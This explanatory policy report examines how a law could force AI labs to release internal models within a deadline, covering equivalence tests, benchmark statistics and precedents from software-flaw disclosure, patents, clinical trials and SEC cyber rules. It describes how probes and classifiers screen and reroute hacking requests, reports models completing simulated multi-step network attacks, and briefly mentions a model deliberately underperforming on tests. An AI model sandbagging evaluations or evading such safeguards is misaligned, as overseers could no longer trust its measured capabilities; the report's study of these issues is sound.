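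The comparison also needs a fixed reference point, such as the best model the lab has released. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points on some test, and after a release the lab improves its internal model by 4 points three times. If each version is compared with the one before it, they always count as equivalent and no new deadline starts, yet the staff end up with a model 12 points better than the public's. Comparing each version with the best released model would catch the gap at the second update, when it reaches 8 points. Current laws give little guidance on this. Kwon and Casper point out that these laws largely leave labs to judge which changes matter.

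### How Claude Fable differs from Claude Mythos

Anthropic's paired models show how differently one set of weights can perform. As with the version 5 pair, the two models in each later pair differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 describes safeguards against hacking that work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all of Fable's traffic. It passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate AI system, which helps decide whether to block the exchange and, on most interfaces, hand it to Opus 4.8. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which relaxes these safeguards for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

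The safeguards make little difference to most customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in June that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the older model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. But the safeguards greatly limit hacking. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive tasks, and by September the company had stopped publishing separate hacking scores for Fable because they nearly matched those of Opus 4.8.

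The safeguards also affect work unrelated to hacking. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% of them and Fable 5.1 solved 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to safeguards being triggered by tasks that involved no hacking. Long jobs are especially likely to be affected. When Anthropic had teams of Fable agents rebuild whole programs, a fallback model took under 1% of all turns but at least one turn in 72% of the runs. The June figure of 95% is therefore a poor guide to the hardest work.

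Users can't easily tell a weaker model from a more restricted one. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, many users thought it had become less capable. paddo recounts that an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Mythos is a product for approved outsiders and only a stand-in for what Anthropic's staff have. Staff may instead be using an unrestricted "helpful-only" version, and the gap between Fable and that version could be wider than the gap between Fable and Mythos.

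### Four possible tests

A regulator could compare weights, ancestry, an overall score or performance on particular tasks.

| Test | What an auditor compares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Digital fingerprints of the two files | Quick and exact | Ignores everything around the weights |
| Shared lineage | Training records | Shows which models are updates of others | Says nothing about how much an update changed |
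| Merged index | One score drawn from many benchmarks | Covers many abilities at once | Averages away a large gap in one ability |
| Named tasks | Results on listed dangerous or strategic tasks | Measures what the rule is for | Misses abilities that aren't listed and gaps that the tasks are too easy or too hard to show |

The weights test clearly fails for Fable and Mythos, because it would count them as equally capable at hacking. It would also count a model as different after one more afternoon of training, because the fingerprint changes even if nobody using the model could notice a difference.

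A test based on lineage would wrongly count two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview as having the same capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one did so in 6 of 10. The newer one also beat a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. The lineage test would also separate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from the earlier checkpoint, though both completed the company network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

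However, ten attempts are very few. The 95% interval for a difference between 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 runs from about −12 to 72 percentage points, so the doubling might be luck. Knowing the models' lineage wouldn't settle whether it is.

Two models can have similar scores on a capability index and still differ greatly in one ability. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on internal benchmark results, Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Claude Opus 5 scores 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1), so they are practically tied. But Anthropic also gave each model crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. A lab that released Opus 5 and kept Mythos 5.1 for its staff would pass a test that compared the models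 only by their index scores.

Developers can also create such a gap on purpose. In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model still led open-weight models on a general index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so the removal probably did little harm to its other abilities. If an index were a plain average of 50 tests, losing 9.5 points on one test would lower the index by only about 0.2 points.

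A legal rule would also have to specify a fixed version of the index. Anthropic recalculates every score when it adds new models, so an old model's score can shift without any change to the model. The shifts are small, but a model close to a legal threshold could cross it.

Named tasks come closest to what a release limit is meant to control, but a task can be too easy or too hard to distinguish two models. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last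 run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

The two Astra models may differ in capability even though both have perfect records. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and a harder range might show a clear difference between them.

A test can also be too hard to show a difference between two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of "Easy" challenges and 39% of "Hard" ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, so a rule that listed only those would have treated the two as equally capable.

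The choice of task matters just as much within one field. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are about equally good at finding flaws in open-source software, with some success in 78.7% and 79.4% of trials respectively. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on only 4. A list that included finding software flaws but not exploiting them would miss most of the difference.

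Some of the abilities behind the insider-advantage argument are hard to test. Anthropic has an evaluation in which a model runs an influence campaign, but classified the latest result as inconclusive. The scores were close to the top of the scale, and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. A regulator would have even less evidence about political strategy, because nobody can rerun an election to see whether the advice was good.

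AI research is easier to test, because labs have records of real problems that their staff solved. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and tests whether it can find the cause of a fault that engineers later diagnosed. Mythos 5 scored somewhat worse than Mythos Preview on an earlier version of CoBench. This is relevant to whether the launch of Fable 5 in June should count as the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5 comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases, but if the CoBench result is right, research at the lab itself may have been an exception.

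But CoBench also misses some aspects of capability. Opus 5 scores slightly higher on it than Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic's impression is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for that kind of work.

A regulator would do best to use several of these tests for different purposes. If two models had the same weights, the regulator would only need to compare how the lab had set up each copy. Lineage would set a default, under which an updated model inherits the deadline of the model it was built from. A list of named tasks, ranging from easy to nearly impossible, would decide most cases, and an index would catch broad improvements that the list missed. The AI Futures Project suggests combining the list with an index that concentrates on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and includes some private benchmarks. Private benchmarks make it harder for a lab to prepare its models for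 the questions, though they wouldn't stop a model from deliberately underperforming.

METR has already made a rough finding of this kind. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access. METR concluded that the model was likely more capable than current public models. It did not try to estimate how much more capable the model was, and applying a legal margin would require such an estimate.

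### Why the same weights can differ in power

Even without safeguards, the same model performs very differently depending on its setup, and the simplest example is whether it has tools. The table below shows Anthropic's results on two visual tests. In Chartography, a model reads specialised charts. In BenchCAD, it writes code that reproduces a machine part from pictures, and the score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the resulting shape overlaps with the original. The tools let the model run code and crop images.

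| Model | Chartography, no tools | Chartography, tools | BenchCAD, no tools | BenchCAD, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 0.376 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 0.366 | 0.821 |

Letting models use image-cropping tools could change whether two of them fall within a 5-point margin. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 on charts by 13 points without tools and by only 3 with them. On machine parts, Fable 5 and Opus 5 are nearly level without tools, but Opus 5 is far ahead with them.

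Labs also have tools that no customer gets. Kwon and Casper point out that some internal systems can change experimental code and start training runs. A customer with the same weights would have to build substitutes, and could not build some of them however much it spent.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more, which changes what it can do. A lab can fine-tune an internal copy on its own research records, or train it to stop refusing requests. It can also store the changes in a small add-on file and leave the original weights untouched. The fingerprints of the two main files would then still match, so an auditor would need to check for add-ons as well.

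A model also usually does better when it writes out more reasoning before it answers. On a coding benchmark run by Cursor, which makes programming software, the same model, Fable 5.1, scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum effort. For its 32-step range, AISI plots how many steps each model completes against the amount of text it processes, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, because a single figure would hide how much that budget matters. Telling a model to continue can also raise its score. When Fable's unrestricted twin stopped early on a set of browser attacks, an automatic message telling it to keep trying raised its average from 11.8 to 12.6 stages out of 16.

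A higher effort setting can also lower a model's score. On FrontierCode, which grades whether a code change is fit to merge, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more core problems but also made small, unrequested changes, which the graders count as failures. An auditor who ran both models at maximum effort would understate what Fable 5.1 can do.

Most benchmark scores don't reflect speed, because they measure only whether a model solves a task. Anthropic sells a fast mode for version 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. At top speed, a ten-hour job would take about four hours if nearly all of that time is spent generating text. A research group that could afford fast mode for every job would run many more experiments in a month, even though the model's benchmark scores would be the same.

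The number of copies has a similar effect. In Anthropic's program-rebuilding test, five Fable agents working together reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed, at a higher cost. Copies can also make separate attempts at the same problem. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If that is its true rate and the attempts are independent, ten copies have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). The real figure is probably lower, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a lab with a large budget could run enough copies to make an unreliable ability dependable.

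An equivalence test therefore has to fix the conditions, and there are two sensible ways to do it. An auditor can remove the safeguards from both models and give them the same tools and budget, which compares the models themselves. Or the auditor can test each model as its users get it, which compares what insiders and customers can do. AISI used the first method for Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with working safeguards, as in public use. They are a better guide to what a lab's own staff could do.

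The choice between the two comparisons is partly political. If a regulator ignores safeguards, a lab can release a model that refuses to help with AI research and still claim that the public has what its staff have. If the regulator counts every difference, Fable fails the comparison and Anthropic would have to give everyone Mythos, including its hacking ability. The regulator could compromise by writing a list of subjects on which the public version may be weaker and comparing the models fully on everything else. The hardest argument would probably be over whether AI research belongs on that list, because that ability most helps a lab extend its lead.

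### A worked equivalence test

Suppose the conditions are settled and the law allows a margin of 5 percentage points. The auditor gives the internal model 500 tasks and the public model another 500 of the same difficulty. The internal model solves 60% and the public one 55%.

The observed difference is 5 points, but another set of tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 500 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500), or about 3.1 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 11 points. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference in about 95% of such tests.

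The auditor can confirm that the models match only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. It doesn't, since the internal model could be 11 points better. But the interval also includes zero, so the auditor can't show that the models differ at all. Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence than showing that there isn't one, and a rule that treated the two as equivalent would favor small tests, which are less likely to detect a difference.

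The next table shows what happens with more tasks, and with paired results, where both models attempt the same tasks.

| Test design | Internal model | Public model | 95% interval for the difference | Confirms a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 different tasks each | 60% | 55% | −1.1 to 11.1 | No |
| 2,000 different tasks each | 60% | 55% | 1.9 to 8.1 | No |
| The same 500 tasks | 60% | 55% | 1.9 to 8.1 | No |
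| 2,500 different tasks each | 60% | 58% | −0.7 to 4.7 | Yes |
| The same 500 tasks | 60% | 58% | −0.8 to 4.8 | Yes |

More tasks narrow the interval but don't move its centre. If the gap stays at 5 points, no number of tasks will show that it is within a 5-point margin, because half of the interval will always lie above 5 points. A larger test would instead show that the internal model is better. More tasks help a lab pass only if its public model is well within the margin. With a true gap of 2 points, a lab would need to test each model on about 4,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing.

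Pairing, or giving both models the same tasks, saves much of that work. Tasks that both models solve or both fail don't help show which is better, and the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks largely cancels out. The third row assumes that the internal model alone solved 45 tasks and the public model alone solved 20. The last row assumes 30 and 20. The interval narrows as the models succeed and fail together more often, and two versions of one model should do so often. Auditors should therefore use shared tasks whenever they can.

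Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in a model's score less than adding new ones does. In Terminal-Bench-Science, each model attempts 70 scientific tasks, typically ten times each. If all 700 attempts were independent, the standard error would be at most about 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points. This is because a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time on two-thirds of the tasks, so later attempts at those tasks add little information.

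The real scores of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are very close to the invented ones. They differ by 5.1 points, and Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. If the two results are independent, the interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 10 points, so two models with identical weights would fail to meet a 5-point margin on that test.

Requiring a match on many tasks makes passing harder still. Suppose the law requires a match on ten tasks, and a public model that should pass has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A regulator could demand larger tests, allow a wider margin for each task or require a match only on the most important ones.

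The law would also have to specify who loses when a result is unclear, such as when the internal model scores 60% and the public model 55%, each on 500 different tasks. If the regulator has to prove that the public model is worse, the lab passes, so it benefits from keeping its tests small. If the lab has to prove that the models match, it must either pay for a better test or release a better model. Labs could likewise have to prove that an update is a real improvement to get a new deadline. If the update scored 60% and the model it replaced scored 55% on tests of this size, the old deadline would still apply.

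## What have deadlines on secrecy achieved in other fields?

Deadlines on secrecy have worked best where an outsider already knew the secret and published it when time ran out, and worst where a regulator had to pursue each late organisation and seldom did. No government has set a deadline for releasing an AI model, so the closest evidence comes from software flaws, patents, clinical trials and cyberattacks on listed companies. The table's column on software flaws describes the rules a Google team followed until November 2026, and its other columns describe US law.

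| | Software flaws | Patents | Clinical trials | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The software's maker receives a report of the flaw | The inventor starts to profit from the invention | Researchers finish collecting data on the trial's main outcome | The company decides that the attack is material |
| Length | 90 days | One year | One year | Four business days |
| Extensions | 14 days, if a fix is nearly ready | None | About two years for products awaiting approval; others for good cause | Normally 120 days at most, for national security or public safety |
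| Penalty | Publication of the unfixed flaw | Loss of the right to a patent | Daily fines; loss of federal grants | Action by the securities regulator |
| Measured result | 96.9% fixed in time | No compliance rate | 41% reported in time | No compliance rate |

### Software flaws

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it tells the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) and gives them 90 days to fix it. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the vendor met that deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. A flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published the details anyway, and attackers could read them too. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor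 had only seven days, plus a possible three-day grace period.

The team turned to deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came. Project Zero's FAQ (2019, updated July 2025) reports much better results since then. From February 2015, when the team introduced its 14-day grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the other 60, or 3.1%, without a fix.

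These figures show that vendors usually met the deadline, but not how much it sped them up. Schoen (2022) found that the average time to fix a bug the team reported fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so something else must have changed. About two-thirds of the improvement came from a mixed group of smaller vendors whose membership may have changed. If Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had received reports in the same proportions in both years, their combined average would have fallen only from 68 days to 62.

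*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence that publication matters. It found that disclosing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing its fix each day, that increase would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. However, the study measured the effect of actual disclosure, while Project Zero relies mostly on the threat of it.

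Some of the gain may come from delaying fixes for other flaws. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. A release limit could have a similar effect if a lab moved safety staff from its other internal models to the one due for release.

By July 2025 the team had extended the deadline for only ten of 2,103 flaws. Of these, Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processor chips, stayed secret the longest, at 216 days.

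*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) tightened the team's rules further on 13 November 2026, announcing that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. AI now lets attackers work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days no longer protects users. AI has also raised the number of flaws the team finds, from a few a year in some software to several a week, so the team can no longer negotiate over each one. The team phased the change in because the vendors it consulted warned that a sudden change would expose users and that some vendors might give up on a deadline they could not meet.

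Anthropic, which also reports flaws to vendors, has been less consistent in applying its own limit. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the 90-day limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that it had still not published some serious flaws that had passed the old deadline, and it gave the people responsible for the software another 30 days. Anthropic may have had good reasons in each case, but a deadline is weaker when the enforcer has to decide each time whether to apply it. A release limit would therefore be stronger if the law set the date and the lab had to obtain any extension before then.

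Project Zero also announced a trial of partial disclosure in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expired, but nothing about how the flaw worked. A regulator could similarly publish that a lab has a new internal model and the date its time limit expires, so that outsiders would know when to complain.

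Project Zero can enforce its deadline without the vendor's help, because it found the flaw and can publish the details itself. A regulator enforcing a release deadline would not normally have a copy of the lab's model or the chips to run it for the public, so it would depend on the lab's cooperation when the lab had most to lose by cooperating.

### Patents

A US patent gives an inventor about 20 years of exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. Without a deadline, an inventor could make money from a secret process for decades and then patent it, getting far more than 20 years of exclusivity. Patent law prevents this by giving inventors one year to apply after they start to profit. The limit was two years until 1939.

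The leading case on secret processes is the Second Circuit's *Metallizing Engineering Co. v. Kenyon Bearing & Auto Parts Co* (1946). An inventor named Meduna had developed a way to prepare worn machine parts so that sprayed metal would stick to them. He repaired parts for customers without revealing the method, and applied for a patent on 6 August 1942. The court held the patent invalid because he had begun using the method commercially more than a year before applying. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". The ruling did not depend on how much the public had learned from the repaired parts.

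Hand had to overrule one of his own earlier opinions to reach this result. In the earlier case, a company had kept a machine secret while selling what it made, and the court had upheld the patent because buyers could learn nothing about the machine from its output. By 1946 Hand thought that an inventor loses the patent because of what he gained from the secret, regardless of what others could have found out.

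The law now applies the same reasoning to confidential deals. In *Helsinn Healthcare S. A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a sale can still bar a later patent even if the buyer must keep the invention secret. The drug company Helsinn had agreed to supply a partner with an anti-nausea drug at a particular dose, on condition that the partner kept the dose secret. The Court rejected Helsinn's argument that a 2011 reform of patent law made only public sales count.

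The closest parallel to an unreleased AI model is the Federal Circuit's decision in *Celanese International Corporation v. ITC* (2024). Celanese used a secret process in Europe to make Ace-K, an artificial sweetener it sold in the US. It applied for patents on the process on 21 September 2016, more than a year after sales had begun. When Celanese tried to stop a Chinese competitor from importing Ace-K made the same way, the competitor pointed to those sales. Celanese replied that it had sold only the sweetener, not the process. The court rejected this because selling the product was a way of profiting from the process, and Celanese lost its patent claims.

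A lab can profit from an unreleased model in much the same way. It can have the model write software or train a smaller model, then sell the result without giving outsiders access to the original. As in patent law, the time limit for release could start when the lab first sells something the internal model helped make. That would prevent a lab from arguing that a model was still experimental while earning money from it. Courts in patent cases similarly excuse use that is mainly experimental, but Meduna's main purpose was commercial.

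It is less clear how this trigger would apply to a model that a lab uses only for research. Hand would have let an inventor use a process privately for more than a year, because such an inventor gains no advantage over competitors. A lab that uses a model to design its successor gains a large advantage, so on Hand's reasoning it shouldn't benefit from the exception. But the Federal Circuit says the bar applies when an inventor seeks payment from the public for carrying out the process, and a lab might not do that until it sold the successor many months later. A law on AI would therefore have to mention research use explicitly.

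The patent deadline has no compliance rate, because an inventor who misses it breaks no law. An inventor may choose permanent secrecy and go without a patent, as Celanese could have done from the start. The comparison with AI fails here, because a release limit exists to rule out that choice. Losing patent rights would also matter little to a lab that already relies on secrecy to protect its weights and training methods, so an AI law that enforced its deadline by withholding a benefit would have to withhold something else, such as government contracts.

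### Clinical trials

For many clinical trials, a 2007 US law requires the sponsor (the organisation running the trial) to report the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing data collection on the trial's main outcome. Without such a duty, a sponsor can publish its favourable trials and leave the others unpublished, and doctors then overestimate how well a treatment works. Detailed regulations under the law took effect in January 2017.

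Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked the trials whose results were due under the new regulations. Only 41% had reported on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, 2020), and 64% had reported by the time of the study (InSight+). So about two in five of the trials that missed the deadline had reported late ((64 − 41) ÷ 59 ≈ 0.39). Some of the rest may have reported after the study, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that compliance was improving.

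They think the likely reason is that regulators did not enforce the law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, and if the sponsor still hasn't reported 30 days after a formal notice, up to another $10,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation. A sponsor that ignored the notice for a further year could owe over $3.6 million. But the FDA didn't send its first formal notice until April 2021, more than four years after the regulations took effect, so a sponsor deciding in 2019 whether to spend staff time on a report had little reason to expect a fine.

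Fear of fines doesn't explain all the differences between sponsors. Companies complied far more often than universities and hospitals, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time. Companies that need the FDA's approval for their products have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and large ones have staff who routinely handle reporting. Frontier labs are wealthy companies with lawyers, so they might comply more often than a university hospital would. But a lab could gain much more by ignoring a release limit than a sponsor gains by reporting late.

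The public register is the most useful feature of the clinical trials law to copy for AI. Sponsors must register a trial and its expected completion date before they have any results to hide. DeVito and colleagues could therefore identify late sponsors without help from the FDA, and they set up a website that tracks each sponsor. If AI labs had to publicly register the date staff first used each model, journalists and researchers could count the overdue models themselves, although a lab could still leave a model off the register.

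A clinical trial ends on a particular day, and its data don't change afterward. A lab might claim a later deadline by updating its model, but a sponsor can't do this with a finished trial. It would therefore probably be harder to tell which AI models were overdue than the trial figures suggest.

### Cyberattacks on listed companies

Since 18 December 2023, most companies listed in the US have had to tell investors about a material cyberattack within four business days. An attack is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule in July 2023 and gave smaller companies until June 2024 to comply, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

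The four business days start when the company decides that the attack is material, as JD Supra explains, not when the attack happens or the company discovers it. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but it can take weeks to find out what the attackers stole, so the deadline is much less strict than it sounds. A release limit that started when a lab judged its own model to be dangerous or highly capable would have the same weakness.

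A company can delay its report if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the attorney general can add another 30. In extraordinary cases involving national security, the attorney general can add a final 60 days, for a total of 120. Any further delay requires a special order from the SEC.

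The procedure makes disclosure the default. According to guidance from the Department of Justice (2023), the attorney general must act within four business days of the company's decision that the attack is material. Requesting a delay does not pause the deadline, so if the attorney general refuses or doesn't answer in time, the company has to file its report. A release limit could treat requests for more time the same way, so that an overworked agency could not extend a lab's secrecy by failing to reply. This leaves open whether a dangerous model should be released to the public on those terms.

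The government does not regularly publish a count of the delays it grants, but at least two companies have disclosed receiving one. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Department of Justice approved delays in May and June, and the company told investors on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the theft. F5, which makes networking equipment, discovered in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had been inside its systems. It received a delay in September and disclosed the attack on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. Two known cases in nearly three years suggest that companies have not routinely used national security as an excuse. The true number may be higher, because a company whose delay is still running can't mention it.

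Companies have also reported too much. In May 2024 a senior SEC official urged them to use the new form only for material attacks, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Companies were probably filing early to be safe, which fills the record with minor incidents and makes serious ones harder to spot. Labs facing heavy penalties for not declaring a model might likewise declare every checkpoint.

Concealing a cyberattack is risky because the attackers also know about it. In November 2023, a month before the SEC's rule on disclosing cyberattacks took effect, a criminal group that had broken into the software company MeridianLink complained to the SEC that the company had not reported the attack. When a lab quietly uses a new model, there may be no outsider who knows enough to complain, and former employees are the nearest equivalent. The SEC rule also requires companies to disclose only information,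 so it is a useful precedent for making labs declare new models but of little help on making them release those models.

### When the government has to pay for a secret

A lab forced to reveal a trade secret could argue that the government had taken its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

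To get permission to sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data that had cost it more than $23.6 million. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the EPA could publish much of this data and, under certain conditions, use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court agreed that the data was property, because the value of a trade secret lies in keeping it from others, and publication destroys that value.

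Whether the government owed anything depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could disclosure require compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
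| After September 1978 | The EPA could disclose the data under published conditions | No |

The Court found no taking of the most recent data, because Monsanto had known the conditions and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its products.

A release limit would be easier to defend in court if it applied only to models that labs started training after the law passed, because those labs would know the terms before they spent the money. State laws also require confidential summaries on internal use. If a court treated that confidentiality as a promise of secrecy like the one Congress made in 1972, a state that later published the summaries might have to compensate the labs.

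Advance notice may not be enough, however. Monsanto received a government licence in return for its data, but a lab that uses its own model on its own computers asks the government for nothing. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product, in this case raisins, as a special benefit that could justify taking property. A federal appeals court had ruled similarly on trade secrets in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), striking down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Both decisions suggest that a duty to disclose would be safer from legal challenge if Congress attached it to something labs want from the government, such as contracts or access to federal computing facilities.

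How much compensation a lab could claim would also depend on what it had to give up. Publishing a model's weights would destroy their value as a secret, so a lab that had spent a billion dollars on training could claim a very large sum. A lab that only had to sell access through an API would lose much less, and one that only had to declare the model would lose the least.

Monsanto had asked the courts to stop the EPA from disclosing the data. The Supreme Court refused, because the company could sue the government for compensation afterwards. A lab that objected to a federal release limit on the same grounds would probably have to release its model first and then sue for compensation.

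## How long should the limit be?

At the average pace of AI progress from late 2024 to mid-2026, a 90-day limit would let a lab's staff use models about 3.5 points ahead of the public's on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It would also leave time to test most models before release. A smaller lead would require a shorter limit, but testing and repairs take time however fast the field is moving. If progress were more than three times as fast, holding the lead to 3.5 points would require a limit of under 30 days. That would be too short for a 30-day review, unless the review began before most of the staff had the model.

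### The longest limit for a given lead

If frontier models improve by g points a year on Epoch AI's index, a limit of L days lets lab staff use models about g × L ÷ 365 points better than those the public can use. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated g at 14 by fitting a straight line to the 13 models that had set a record on the index since September 2024. The table shows the gap at that rate for five possible limits and, for each, names two public models about that far apart.

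| Limit | Lead at 14 points a year | Public models about that far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 points | o3 and o3-pro |
| 30 days | 1.2 points | GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex |
| 60 days | 2.3 points | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 180 days | 6.9 points | GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 |

In the last pair, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, and Anthropic released Fable 5 exactly 180 days later. Under a 180-day limit, a leading lab's staff could be using a model like Fable 5 while the public had one like GPT-5.2 Pro.

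The formula L = 365 × lead ÷ g converts the lead a legislator considers tolerable into a limit in days, but it can't determine how large that lead should be. A lead of 3.5 points is a convenient working target because it corresponds to about 90 days, but there is no evidence that 3.5 points is safe and 5 is dangerous.

Progress also comes in steps, but the formula treats it as steady. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (November 2026). At 14 points a year, a gain of that size takes 130 days. Suppose a lab gives its staff a model five points better than anything on sale every 130 days, and releases each one after 14 days. Its staff are five points ahead of the public for 14 days and level for the other 116. Their average lead is 0.5 points, which matches the formula.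 A short limit therefore reduces how long a large lead lasts but not its size, so a group that needed only a week with a much better model would still have enough time.

### How far to trust the straight line

The pace of progress has changed before. In an analysis that went further back, Epoch AI found that frontier models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. A 90-day limit would have allowed a lead of 2 points at the earlier pace and 3.7 at the later one.

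The pace may be changing again. In the 153 days between the releases of Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose from 162.5 to 174, or about 27 points a year. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. If progress continues at twice the trend rate, a 90-day limit will allow a lead of nearly 7 points.

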